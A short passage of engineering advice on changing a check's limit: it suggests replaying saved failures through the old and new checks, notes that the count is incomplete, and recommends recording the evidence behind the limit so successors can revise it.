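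Before moving a limit, the team can run its saved failures through the old and new versions of the check and count how many more the new one misses. The count is incomplete because the saved failures are only those somebody noticed. The engineer should also record which four hours justified the new limit. If a later model or a growing city makes the limit unsuitable, her successors can then change it without guessing why it was there.
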